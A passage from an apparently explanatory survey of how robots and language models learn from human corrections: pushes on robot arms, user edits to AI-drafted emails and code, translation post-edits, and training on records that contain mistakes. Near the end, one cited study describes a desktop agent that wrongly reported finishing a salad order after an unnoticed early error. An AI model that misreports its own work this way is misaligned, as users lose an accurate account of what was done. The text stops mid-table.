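Suppose the right place is worth 4 points, each push subtracts 1, and earlier paths count fully (δ = 1). For someone who cares only about the place, the two pushes score 4 + 4 − 2 = 6. Leaving out the second push would have scored 7, so the probability that this person makes both pushes is proportional to exp(6 − 7), or 0.37. For someone who also loses 2 points when the bag is stretched, the pushes score 2 + 4 − 2 = 4. This person couldn't have done better, so the probability is proportional to exp(0), or 1. If the two goals were equally likely at first, the probability that the person cares about the bag is now 1 / 1.37, or 73%. The second push is evidence of that goal because it would be wasted effort for someone who didn't mind a stretched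 bag.

Li and colleagues tested the three readings in two studies. They told participants which goal to pursue, showed them an ideal path, and asked them to correct the robots with as little effort as possible. They then measured how often each reading picked the right reward function from a short list.

In the first study, 15 people used arrow keys to steer simulated robots in a web browser. They completed five rounds with one robot and five with two robots that had to stay a constant distance apart. They could correct only one robot at a time. The sequence reading was the most accurate in both cases. With one robot, the final reading was about as accurate, because people could fix the path almost completely. With two robots, the final reading was much less accurate.

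In the second study, nine people pushed real robot arms carrying a bag of groceries, five times each. There were three possible reward functions, so guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Reading | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sequence | 82% |
| Final path | 53% |
| Independent pushes | 31% |

The independent reading used every push but did worse than the final reading, which used only the final path. It sometimes pointed to the right goal at first, then moved away from it as more pushes came in. Like the observer who misread the deleted reproach, it relied on the wrong model of how people behave.

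People could push only one arm at a time, so the final path might keep the right distance from the hat in some parts and keep the bag in shape in others, without doing both throughout. Someone who saw only that path couldn't tell whether the person wanted this compromise or couldn't avoid it.

Both studies were small, and Li and colleagues chose the two-robot tasks because one push would interfere with another. The results suggest that the sequence of pushes matters most when people can't fully achieve what they want. When they can, the final path may be enough, though the robot has to wait for it.

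### Changes the person didn't mean to make

When people move their own arms, they tend to leave harmless errors alone, so an observer can learn from what they don't correct. A push on a robot arm is less precise. In the earlier example, the person wanted to move the cup away from the laptop but also lowered it by accident, and the robot learned from both changes.

Losey and colleagues try to prevent this by assuming that each push is meant to change only one feature, and updating only the weight of the feature that changed most. In the example, distance changed by 0.3 and height by 0.1, so the robot would update only the weight on distance. They tested this rule on a simulated person who tended to pull the cup towards themselves while trying to lower it. The simulated person corrected the robot at an average of 5.2 time steps when it updated every weight, and 3.6 when it updated one per push.

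Twelve people then tried both versions on a real arm. When the cup's angle and height were both wrong, the robot learned more accurate weights by updating one at a time. When only the height was wrong, the one-at-a-time version was better at leaving the angle alone but learned the height less accurately. In both tasks, it made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants noticed that they had less to undo, but they didn't push any less. If an accidental change is larger than the intended one, the rule will keep the accidental change and discard the intended one.

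### Goals the robot has no feature for

A robot that accounts only for height and distance from laptops can't correctly interpret a push meant to keep its arm away from a sleeping cat. If the push lowers the arm, the robot may conclude that the person wants the cup lower. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) describes two earlier responses to this problem. In one, Andreea Bobu and colleagues had the robot estimate how well its known features explained a correction, so that it could rely less on corrections they explained badly. This should help with the cat, unless the push also happens to move the arm away from a laptop. The robot would then wrongly attribute the push to the laptop and have no reason to discount it.

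The other response, Feature Expansive Reward Learning, teaches the robot a new feature. The person guides the arm from where the feature is strong to where it is weak, such as from directly above a laptop to well away from it. But if a cup stands next to the laptop, the arm moves away from both, and the robot can't tell which one matters. The movement may also change the arm's posture and take it away from the table's edge.

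Ngui and colleagues suggest moving the objects instead. The robot repeats the same motion while the person rearranges the scene until the motion is acceptable. If the person moves only the laptop, neither the cup nor the arm's posture can explain why the motion became acceptable. In a simulated test with a cup beside a laptop, none of their programs learned that only the laptop mattered when the examples moved the arm. When the laptop moved instead, one program learned roughly the right area to avoid, while others avoided too large an area. The researchers produced all the examples themselves and haven't yet tested whether people find it natural to correct a robot this way.

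Rearranging the scene can also express goals that don't concern the robot's path. Someone who wants a cup kept away from a laptop can move the cup, but couldn't convey that goal by pushing an empty robot arm.

### When people step in

If people always corrected a robot when it was going wrong, leaving it alone would be a sign of approval. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, tested this with 60 people, who each watched a robot arm try to put 64 blocks into holes of matching colours. The robot was on course to succeed 75% of the time for half of the participants and 25% of the time for the others. People were more likely to let the worse robot fail and to correct the better one unnecessarily, although the researchers had expected them to trust the better robot too much and miss its mistakes. Perhaps those with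 the worse robot got tired of correcting it, since it was heading for failure in 48 of the 64 trials. Whatever the reason, a lack of corrections shouldn't be counted as approval when a robot often fails.

The moment when a person steps in can help reveal their goal. If the robot is moving smoothly towards the red hole and someone grabs it, they probably don't want the block there. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, studied 3,585 corrections by 120 people doing the same task. They trained a program to predict when people would intervene for each possible goal, then used Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the timing.

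Combining the timing with where people grabbed the arm and which way they first moved it gave a better estimate of the goal than either did alone, but only for corrections that began in the first 90% of the robot's path. With later corrections included, adding the timing made the estimate worse than using position and direction alone. In this task, the timing was useful only for estimating the goal before the person let go, because people usually released the arm so close to the goal that the release point was almost enough to identify it.

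Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 of these corrections to compare what happened before and after people stepped in. One program learned that each point on the corrected path was better than the matching point on the path it replaced. Another was given only the robot's motion before the correction and learned that it got steadily worse until the person intervened. The first program's estimate of the true goal had an error of 0.07, where 0 is perfect, and the second's had an error of 0.16. A program that treated each correction as a single comparison between two whole paths had an error of 0.70, so the details of the corrected path were useful.

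The second program did fairly well considering that it knew nothing about the correction except when it began. It was also better at predicting when people would step in. Combining the two sources improved the estimate of the goal, but by too little to rule out chance. All of these programs learned from examples labelled with the true goal, and a robot in someone's home wouldn't have those labels.

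### Which kind of feedback is most informative

The answer depends partly on how much feedback the robot can get. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, measured how many possible reward functions remained after different kinds of feedback in a small simulated grid. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations ruled out the most reward functions and emergency stops the fewest. A single demonstration can rule out many because it shows that one path is at least as good as every alternative from the same starting point.

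With unlimited feedback, comparisons ruled out the most possible goals, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops. A robot never learns which of two bad paths is worse from perfect demonstrations, however many it sees. Comparisons can rank any two paths. Corrections can also rank two bad paths, but only if both start in the same place. Jeon and colleagues found a similar pattern when they let a program choose which feedback to ask for. Demonstrations were best at first, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning.

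Larian and colleagues also prove that unlimited feedback in one environment may not be enough. If a laptop always sits at the edge of the table, pushes at that table can't show whether the person cares about the laptop or the edge, no matter how many there are. Their method therefore first chooses varied environments, then the most informative feedback within each.

The experiments used two simulated games with 50 layouts each, and ten layouts were held back to test how well the learned rewards carried over. In a simple grid game, the robot behaved perfectly in the new layouts whichever kind of feedback it had learned from, but it made serious mistakes after the same amount of randomly chosen feedback. In a game about avoiding lava, it learned more from random emergency stops than from random comparisons. The most important thing to learn was not to touch the lava, and the stops tended to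 happen just before the robot did so. Two randomly chosen paths rarely differed in how much lava they touched.

The simulated teacher knew the true reward function and never made a mistake. Real people would make some mistakes with any kind of feedback, but the problem may be worse for corrections than for comparisons. Someone choosing between two recorded paths can't tilt the cup by accident, and each choice can be interpreted without knowledge of what the person plans to do next.

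## Edits to machine-written text and code

Suppose the employee who can't make Thursday's meeting asks an AI assistant to write the email. The assistant writes, "I can't make Thursday, which you have already moved twice. Could we meet on Monday instead?" The employee deletes the reproach and sends the rest. Translators call a machine draft corrected by a person a *post-edit*.

When an employee deletes a reproach from an email that an AI assistant drafted, the employee is correcting a machine, as someone does by pushing a robot arm. Recording the correction takes no extra effort, because the employee needed the email anyway and the assistant's software already has both versions. The assistant wrote the reproach, so only the employee's reaction to it is evidence about the employee.

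### Putting a preference into words

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, set up the problem of learning from edits in a way that later work has borrowed. In each round, an assistant writes a draft and the user edits it. The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the draft into the edited version. The aim is to keep the total edit distance over all rounds low.

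Their method, CIPHER, describes the user's preferences in words, such as "bullet points" or "informal". It handles a new request like this:

1. Find the most similar past requests, and merge the preferences inferred for them into one description.
2. Write a draft that follows the description.
3. Compare the draft with the user's post-edit. If they differ by more than a set amount, ask a language model what preference would explain the changes. Otherwise, keep the description.

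The model itself needs no retraining, and users can read the descriptions and correct them.

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on a user simulated by GPT-4, whose preferences for each kind of document they had written in advance. Emails about a personal problem had to be informal, conversational and short, with no closing. Reports to superiors had to be structured and respectful, with a professional greeting and closing. The assistant wasn't told which kind of document it was writing.

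Over 200 rounds, the best versions of CIPHER reduced the total edit distance by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with an assistant that learned nothing. Two other methods inferred a single preference and applied it to every document, and their summaries needed more editing than those of the assistant that learned nothing. A preference inferred from edits to one document, such as a note to a friend, can be wrong for another, such as a report to a boss.

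Fewer edits didn't always mean the assistant had understood the user better. The version of CIPHER whose emails needed the least editing inferred a description of the user's preferences that was closest to the right one 36% of the time, where guessing would score 25%. Another version scored 49%, but its emails needed about 50% more editing. Each version was run only three times, so this ranking may not be reliable.

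### Three signals in one edit

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) examines how to retrain the model itself on a log of edits. It points out that each edit provides three training signals, which researchers usually study separately. Let x be the request, y the draft and y′ the edited draft, and let π(y | x) be the probability that the model writes y given x.

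One option is to treat the post-edit as an example to imitate. This is *supervised fine-tuning*, further training of a model to reproduce given outputs. Its loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

−log π(y′ | x),

averaged over the log. The loss falls as the tactful email becomes more likely. The draft doesn't appear in the formula, so the model never learns that there was a reproach to delete.

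The draft and the post-edit can also form a *preference pair*, two outputs for the same request with one marked as better. A common way to train on pairs is *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), with the loss

−log σ(b × [log(π(y′ | x) / π₀(y′ | x)) − log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))]),

where π₀ is the model before training, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), and a larger b keeps the model closer to where it started. This is the noisily rational model again, applied to a choice between two texts.

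With b = 1, if training makes the tactful email twice as likely and the draft half as likely, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22. It would fall by the same amount if the tactful email became half as likely and the draft one-eighth as likely. The DPO loss depends on how much the tactful email's likelihood rises relative to the draft's, so training can reduce the loss even while making the better text less likely than before.

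The third signal is the amount of editing. The employee deleted 6 of the draft's 16 words, so the cost c is 6/16, or 0.375. A program f learns to predict the cost of a draft by minimising

(f(x, y) − c)²,

and the model then learns to write drafts that minimise, on average,

f(x, y) + b × log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)).

In their analysis, Misra and colleagues use the highest cost predicted by any program that fits the log reasonably well, so the model can't benefit from optimistic guesses about unfamiliar drafts.

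The cost is the least detailed of the three. Changing "Monday" to "Tuesday" would have a cost of only 1/16, although the wrong day could do more harm than the reproach.

### When each signal fails

To compare the signals, Misra and colleagues assume that users edit according to a *balance equation*:

P(edit y into y′) / P(edit y′ into y) = π\*(y′ | x) / π\*(y | x),

where π\* is the best possible model for the user. If that model would write the tactful email nine times as often as the reproachful one, then a user who gets the reproachful draft is nine times as likely to delete the reproach as a user who gets the tactful draft is to add it. They also assume that any draft has at least some probability, γ, of becoming the ideal text in a single edit.

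The balance equation leaves out effort. A user who would like a warmer closing may not bother to write one, but deleting a closing takes a second. If many users behave like this, a method that uses the equation could infer that they like short emails.

Under these assumptions, each signal has a different weakness:

- Imitation fails when users fix only some of what is wrong. However long the log, the remaining error can be as large as a constant times (1 − γ) times the distance between the original model and the best one.
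- Preference pairs don't have this limit, because a partial improvement is still an improvement. But they rely on the balance equation, and the log has to cover the kinds of text that the trained model might write.
- Learning from the cost works well when the cost is simple to predict and the original model already writes good drafts fairly often. If it never does, the log contains no evidence that good drafts need little editing.

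Misra and colleagues tested the first two on the tasks that Gao and colleagues had designed, again with a language model as the user and preferences written in advance. A *strong* user edited the draft to meet every preference for that kind of document. A *weak* user edited it to meet only some of them, chosen at random. The assistant trained on logs from one kind of user, but the test always used a strong user. The table gives the average edit distance as a fraction of the draft's length, so lower is better.

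| Training | Summaries, strong user's log | Summaries, weak user's log | Emails, strong user's log | Emails, weak user's log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses added together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

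As the theory predicts, imitation worked less well when the log came from a weak user, especially for summaries. Training on preference pairs worked better than imitation on both weak users' logs, but on the strong user's summaries it made the assistant worse than it was without training. Models trained on pairs also tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, so the researchers had to trim their output.

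The last row uses the cost to choose among the three trained models. The assistant tries each one, then favours the one whose output has needed the least editing. Like one of the exploring demonstrators described earlier, it makes an allowance for options it has rarely tried. Misra and colleagues didn't train a model on the cost itself because that was difficult to implement.

Both ways of combining signals avoided the worst failures. In its worst setting, each was about 0.16 behind the best method, while imitation was 0.58 behind and preference pairs were 0.87 behind. The results were similar when a different language model played the user in the test.

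These results don't show how well the methods would work with real users, because the simulated users had fixed preferences and always knew what they were. Even the weak user neglected preferences at random, whereas a person in a hurry would probably fix the most embarrassing problem and leave the ones that take thought.

### When imitation brings the draft back

Professional translators have been correcting machine drafts for years, and companies usually publish the post-edit and throw the draft away. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* that this wastes information, because comparing the draft with the post-edit shows what the translator thought was wrong. Post-edits may also be a more reliable record of preferences than asking people to choose between two plausible translations. People making that choice must weigh fluency against accuracy and terminology,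 and they often disagree, whereas a post-editor sets out to improve the draft.

Berger and colleagues trained a language model on 7,000 German post-edits of Wikipedia translations and 9,290 Russian ones of text from Microsoft Office. For the preference pairs, they used a relative of DPO with the loss

(d − 1/(2b))²,

where d is the expression in square brackets in the DPO loss. Training therefore aims for a fixed gap between the two texts instead of widening it forever.

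Training the model to imitate the German post-edits made both the post-edits and the rejected drafts more likely, even though the model was not trained on the drafts. The two texts share most of their words, so a model that learns to write one also gets better at writing the other. In Russian, the likelihood of the drafts rose more than that of the post-edits.

The table shows the gap on new examples, which is the average log-probability of the post-edits minus that of the drafts.

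| Training | German gap | German post-edit more likely | Russian gap | Russian post-edit more likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.049 | 58% | 0.161 | 59% |
| Imitation | 0.073 | 62% | 0.133 | 57% |
| Preference pairs | 0.134 | 68% | 0.217 | 62% |
| Imitation, then pairs | 0.157 | 70% | 0.263 | 63% |

Training on pairs taught the model to separate the better text from the worse one, but not necessarily how to produce either. The untrained model was bad at translating into Russian and often translated its instructions instead of the text, and training on pairs alone didn't fix this. On one automatic measure of translation quality, the model trained only on pairs scored 73 out of 100 in Russian, while the model trained only by imitation scored 94. Imitation followed by pairs gave the best results overall, though in German it was less than a point ahead of imitation alone on the same measure.

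### Old corrections for a new model

A post-editor who fixes a clumsy sentence usually keeps whatever is good enough, so the result stays close to the draft. This effect, often called *anchoring*, becomes a problem when the draft came from a worse system than the one being trained.

In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) studied this at Amazon, where replacing a translation model leaves the company with corrections of the old model's drafts. They measured the edit rate, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another relative to length, across 24,220 sentences and other short segments translated from English into Hindi. The corrected translations had an average edit rate of 0.426 from the old model's drafts and 0.517 from a newer model's translations. They were closer to the old draft in 55% of cases and to the new translation in 24%, with the rest tied. The new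 model's typical wording could explain some of the difference, but the two rates should have been about the same if the editors had translated from scratch.

An old assistant might write stiff emails full of reproaches, while a new one writes natural emails with an occasional reproach. The edited versions of the old emails are tactful but still stiff. If the new assistant imitates them, it will learn to be stiff. It should learn from the difference between the old drafts and their edited versions, without copying either.

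Ordinary preference training doesn't reliably do this. DPO can make a stiff post-edit more likely, as long as it raises the draft's likelihood by less. It has no direct way to keep the new assistant from getting worse at emails it already writes well. It also scores each text as a whole, when the problem may be a few words.

Dhaipule and colleagues' method, StalePO, uses the loss

σ(r′) − σ(r′ − r) + λ × max(0, log(π₀(own) / π(own))),

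where r′ and r measure how much training has raised the log-probability of the post-edit and the old draft, and "own" is a translation that the new model wrote before training. Suppose that r′ = 1 and r = −1. The first two terms come to 0.73 − 0.88 = −0.15. If r′ = −1 and r = −3 instead, they come to 0.27 − 0.88 = −0.61. The gap is the same, and DPO would score the two cases equally, but StalePO favours making both texts less likely, and the old draft most of all.

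The last term penalises the model if its earlier translation becomes less likely, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The quantities r′ and r also include a token-by-token comparison of the new model's predictions before and during training, so that changes in one part of a sentence don't cancel out changes in another.

The researchers picked Hindi post-edits that made the style more modern or fixed punctuation. Another language model then checked 5,000 new translations for seven kinds of problem, and professional translators checked 2,000. The table shows how many percentage points training added to the share of translations that passed.

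| Training | All seven checks | Style | Fluency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | +1.8 | +2.0 | +12.1 | +1.5 |
| DPO | −0.4 | +1.0 | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| StalePO without the token-level term | +7.4 | +15.4 | +16.9 | −6.4 |
| StalePO | +14.9 | +20.9 | +16.5 | −5.4 |
| StalePO, checked by people | +13.8 | +15.9 | +37.3 | −3.5 |

Any one of StalePO's three parts used alone changed the overall pass rate by less than a point.

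The improvement made the translations less accurate, because the model sometimes simplified translations that didn't need it. According to the human checkers, most of the new errors were minor, such as a few words left in English. Still, a model that learns the direction of people's corrections may not learn when to stop. This model often used a Hindi spelling of the English word "enter" where the post-editors had kept a formal Hindi word. That choice was right, because Amazon's style guide, which was part of the prompt, calls for the conversational form. Without a guide, it would be hard to know whether the editors had kept the formal word because it was already in the draft or because they preferred it.

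Similarity to the post-edits was a poor test of quality. Imitation raised BLEU, which measures overlapping wording, by 8.4 points on a 100-point scale, while StalePO scored lower than the untrained model.

With 10,000 unselected Turkish post-edits, StalePO added 4.6 points overall and accuracy rose slightly, but no people checked the results. Dhaipule and colleagues recommend the method only for old corrections. Imitating post-edits makes more sense when they are better than the model's own work in every respect.

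### Professional writers edit AI prose

The purpose of a correction is less obvious in fiction and essays than in translation, where there is a source text to be faithful to. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, paid 18 professional writers to improve 1,057 paragraphs written by three language models. The writers made 8,035 edits and labelled each with a reason. The most common reasons were awkward wording (28%), poor sentence structure (20%), unnecessary explanation (18%) and cliché (17%).

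Without the labels, it would be hard to tell why the writers made their edits. Three writers edited the same 50 paragraphs. Two called the phrase "the numbers glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle" a cliché and rewrote it, while the third called it unnecessary and cut it. Another phrase in the same paragraph bothered two of the writers, for different reasons, and the third left it alone.

The writers also rated each paragraph before and after editing. Paragraphs they rated lower got more editing, but the correlation was only −0.31, so differences in rated quality accounted for about a tenth of the variation in the amount of editing. Some of the rest may come from differences between the writers. On the shared paragraphs, one averaged 9.4 edits and the others 6.0 and 6.3. An assistant that learned from edit distance could wrongly infer that a writer who edits heavily is unhappy with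 the text.

To check whether the edits were improvements, twelve of the writers ranked versions of 200 paragraphs without knowing where each version came from. Three writers judged each paragraph, and none saw paragraphs they had worked on before. They ranked the writer-edited version first 65% of the time and the unedited original last 60% of the time. A version edited by a language model usually ranked between the two. This supports treating an edited version as better than its draft, at least when the editor is a professional with time to think, though tastes clearly differ.

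In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) used these edits to train reward models. They turned 1,000 of the edited paragraphs into preference pairs and separate quality scores. A draft and its edited version differ mainly where a writer saw a problem, whereas two drafts in an ordinary comparison may both be full of clichés and differ in dozens of other ways.

On a benchmark of 4,729 judgements about writing, their best reward model agreed with people 74% of the time, while most general-purpose language models did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. About a quarter of the benchmark came from the same collection of edits, but the model also did well on the four other sources. When nine experienced writers compared new texts, they agreed with the reward model 66% of the time, or 72% when it scored the texts more than a point apart.

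### How people edit when it's their own work

The professional writers were paid to improve every paragraph, but people who use an assistant for their own work have less patience. Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, collected 53,600 edits by 1,141 programmers who had accepted code suggested by an AI assistant. Most either kept nearly all of the code or got rid of it. Programmers abandoned 31% of suggestions within 15 minutes, and 21% of first edits removed the suggestion.

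Deleting machine-written text or code is a correction, but like switching off a robot, it reveals little about the goal. A model trained to imitate the result would learn to write nothing. The edits before the deletion can be more useful. When programmers began by customising the code, for example by renaming a variable, they deleted the code in their next edit 23% of the time. This suggests that they had a use for the code and then found that it didn't fit. A log with only the first and last versions would omit the customising edit.

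Liang and colleagues also tested whether models could predict the final code from the suggestion and the programmer's first edit. Leading models did poorly. They tended to change too much and often undid what the programmer had just done. Training smaller models on real edits improved their predictions, but least for edits that changed what the code did, which made up 56% of all edits.

One edit can also serve several purposes. In *PePe*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022) collected post-edits from users of a live English-Korean translation service. In one example, a user corrected a grammatical error and replaced a correct word with a synonym they apparently preferred. The first change would suit almost anyone, but the second may suit only that user.

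Lee and colleagues built a model that learned both general corrections and individual tastes. For translations into Korean, the BLEU score against users' own post-edits was 64.9 for the raw translation, 68.4 with general corrections, and 70.5 with the personal parts added, so general corrections accounted for more of the gain. The personal parts needed a lot of data, and the researchers could use them only for people with more than 100 edits, which left 30 users for translation into Korean and 70 for translation into English.

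An assistant could also ask users whether it has understood them. *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps people organise a series of talks. It turns their edits to emails and plans into templates and written rules, which they can check and change. When a speaker asks to appear by video and no rule covers this, the system stops and asks the user. Ten people tried it over two days and became more comfortable with handing over tasks, though they still wanted control over unusual cases. Written rules are easier to check than changes inside a model, but the users' comfort doesn't show that the rules were right.

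### When the user changes nothing

Suppose the assistant ends the employee's next email with "Kind regards", and the employee sends it unchanged. The employee may like the phrase, not care about it, or not have read that far.

Researchers treat unedited drafts differently. Gao and colleagues take little or no editing as confirmation that the inferred preference was right. That is reasonable for their simulated user, which checks each draft against its preferences and edits only if the draft doesn't meet them. Imitation training treats an unedited draft as a model answer, and scoring drafts by how much they were edited gives it a perfect score. A preference pair made from an unedited draft provides no information, because both texts are the same. Lee and colleagues discarded unedited translations as noise.

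The choice can affect a large share of the data. In Berger and colleagues' collections, translators left 57% of the Russian drafts unedited but only 6% of the German ones. The overall edit rate was also much lower for Russian, so those drafts may have been better, but the texts, translation systems and editors all differed between the two collections.

How much an unedited draft reveals depends on how carefully the user reads. Suppose half of an assistant's drafts are right, and the user leaves all of those alone. A careful user also lets through 10% of the bad drafts, and a hurried one lets through 70%. For the careful user, the probability that an unedited draft is right is

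0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 0.91.

For the hurried user, the probability is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.35), or about 0.59, barely higher than before. Hurried users also leave more drafts unedited, so a log that pools all users will contain more of this weaker evidence.

Other edits in the same draft can help show whether the employee accepted a phrase they left unchanged. If they fixed the sentences before and after it, they probably read the phrase and found it acceptable. It may still have been only good enough, like the wording that post-editors keep from an old translation.

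The assistant could also vary the phrase, just as Powers disturbed a quantity to see whether anyone would restore it. If the employee changes "Cheers" to "Kind regards" but never the reverse, leaving "Kind regards" alone is a sign of approval. If they leave both alone, they either don't mind or aren't reading. A deliberate mistake, such as the wrong day for the meeting, would show which, but an employee who wasn't reading would send the email uncorrected.

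## Training a model on work that contains mistakes

A record of someone's work can help an observer infer what they wanted, and a developer can also use it to train a model to do the same kind of work. The deleted reproach in the email helps an observer infer the goal because the writer rejected it. But it's a problem in training, because a model that imitates the whole record also learns to type the reproach.

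### Why imitation copies the mistake

The writing of the email has four steps:

1. Type "I can't make Thursday".
2. Type "which you have already moved twice".
3. Delete those words.
4. Type "Could we meet on Monday instead?" and send.

Applied to this record, the loss for supervised fine-tuning is

−Σ log π(step t | everything before it),

and the sum treats step 2 like any other. Suppose that 20% of writers type the reproach and all of them delete it. A model that fits their records perfectly will also type it 20% of the time and always delete it, which only wastes effort. But if the model forgets to delete it one time in twenty, 1% of its emails will go out with the reproach. An agent that acts as it goes, for example by paying bills, may not be able to undo step 2 at all.

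Training only on records that end well doesn't solve this. *GeoDisaster* (2026), which trains agents to analyse disasters from geographic data, points out that a run can succeed even though one step broke the rules, because later steps made up for it. A model that imitates such runs learns to tolerate violations. *GeoDisaster* therefore replaces each wrong action with a correct one for the same situation.

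### Ways to keep the mistake out of the lesson

Another remedy is to leave the mistake in the record but remove its term from the sum. The model then learns what to do after typing a reproach without learning to type one. *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026) does this for agents that work with satellite images. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) trains only on the repair, with the loss

−Σ log π(repair token j | problem, mistaken start, earlier repair tokens).

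Someone has to decide which steps are mistakes. In *SWE-Lego*, Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to fix software bugs and left out steps that led to an execution error, such as a failed command or test. Together with training on easier tasks first, this added 3.8 percentage points to the share of bugs that a 32-billion-parameter model fixed. The rule is easy to apply, but it can leave out good steps, as when a programmer runs a failing test on purpose to reproduce a bug. It also misses mistakes that don't produce an error message, such as a tactless sentence.

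Developers can instead label each step. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes records that store what a student model did at each step, a teacher's score and reasons, and whether the teacher took over. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) finds bad steps by comparing a failed run with a successful run of the same task and locating where they diverge. The researchers use the labels to train a second model to warn the agent about likely mistakes. Because most steps are good, they discard many of those steps so that the second model doesn't learn to give no warnings.

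A simpler kind of label goes in front of the whole example. *Learning from Mistakes* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) mentions earlier methods that mark training examples as correct or incorrect. The model can learn from both, and users can then ask for the correct kind.

The words a writer deleted and the words typed in their place can form a preference pair, much like a draft and its post-edit. Training on the pair teaches the model to avoid the mistake. The model may need this as well as training on the repair, which teaches it what to do after making a mistake.

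### Why flawless demonstrations leave a model stranded

A developer who trains a model only on polished demonstrations avoids these problems, but the model then sees no examples of how to recover from a mistake. For instance, recordings of a driver who never leaves the lane don't show how to steer back into it.

Suppose a model makes a mistake on 1% of steps in situations the expert encountered, but after its first mistake it's in unfamiliar situations and gets every later step wrong. It will make about 0.5 mistakes on average in a 10-step task and about 37 in a 100-step task. If it could recover immediately, the averages would be 0.1 and 1. Without recovery, a task ten times as long leads to about 70 times as many mistakes.

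Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start from this problem. If the model's error rate in the expert's situations is ε and the task has T steps, the model's total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. Their solution, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), works like this:

1. Train a model on the expert's demonstrations.
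2. Let the model act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what they would do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain the model, and go back to step 2.

The expert says what to do in the situations that the model's mistakes lead to, so the model sees the results of its mistakes without imitating them. With enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about uTε plus a constant, where T is the length of the task, ε is the error rate in the situations collected during training, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small, and the extra cost grows at most in proportion to T. When a mistake is permanent, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

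*ReTerm* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models that type commands into a computer. The researchers saved a model's failed attempts, restored the computer to the state it had been in, and had a stronger model carry on from there. They told the stronger model only that the attempt had failed, so it had to work out why. This produced about 10,000 good repairs, and the researchers trained the weaker model only on the stronger model's part of them.

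### Teaching robots to back up and try again

Ordinary robot demonstrations contain few recoveries. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined a sample of a widely used robot dataset and found that 3.7% of recordings showed the robot going back to an earlier state to try again.

The method deliberately collects examples of recovery. A two-armed robot first learns from ordinary demonstrations, then attempts the task while a person watches. When failure looks likely, the person takes control, moves the robot back to a familiar position, completes that part of the task and ends the run. The robot trains on what the person did and on its own fully successful runs, but not on the movements that led to trouble.

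A robot hanging a shirt can often return to the start more easily than it can finish the task, because many starting positions work but the shirt has to end up properly on the hanger. If each attempt works 60% of the time and the robot can always return to the start, it has a 94% chance of succeeding within three attempts.

With 5 hours of data, the robot hung up a shirt in 78.3% of 60 trials. An earlier system, ALOHA Unleashed, succeeded 75.0% of the time on a similar task after about 89 hours of clean demonstrations. The two systems used different robots and models, so the data alone may not explain the difference. For a fairer comparison, the researchers collected more clean demonstrations for their own robot. The advantage was smaller, but recovery data was still at least twice as efficient.

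### Mathematics problems with inserted errors

*Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential early experiment that used artificial school mathematics problems. A program wrote the solutions and inserted errors, such as starting to calculate a total before working out the numbers to add. It put a marker immediately after each error to cancel it, then continued the solution correctly.

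The models trained on problems that took up to 15 operations. On problems that took 23 operations, a model trained on error-free solutions got 78% right, while one trained on solutions with an error rate of 50% got about 94%. Both saw the same amount of text, so the second model saw fewer problems.

The models rarely copied the errors. With an error rate of 20%, they cancelled a step fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. Removing the errors from the loss also made little difference to accuracy.

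This may be because the errors were random. Suppose there are two correct next steps and eight wrong ones, and half of the solutions contain an error here. Each correct step then has a probability of 25% and each wrong one about 6%, so a model that picks the most likely step will be right. Human mistakes tend to cluster, as the faulty subtraction rules showed. If half of all students made the same mistake, it would be the most likely step, and copying would be a much bigger problem.

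After a model had trained on error-free solutions, adjusting a small number of extra parameters didn't teach it to correct errors, but retraining the whole model with enough data did.

### Learning from an agent's own failures

Real errors can stay hidden for much longer. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate a desktop computer. In one case, a user asked for their usual salad order. The agent failed to open the order history at step 3, but the problem became apparent only at step 43, when the agent wrongly reported that it had finished. Across 602 failures, the median delay was 17 steps.

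The researchers restored the computer to a point after the mistake and had a model finish the task with hints about what had gone wrong. They kept the attempts that succeeded, removed the hints, and used the results for training. For comparison, they trained the same model on an equal amount of text from successful runs of the same tasks.

| Training | Noticed an earlier error | Completed a new task from the start |
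|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 9.2% |
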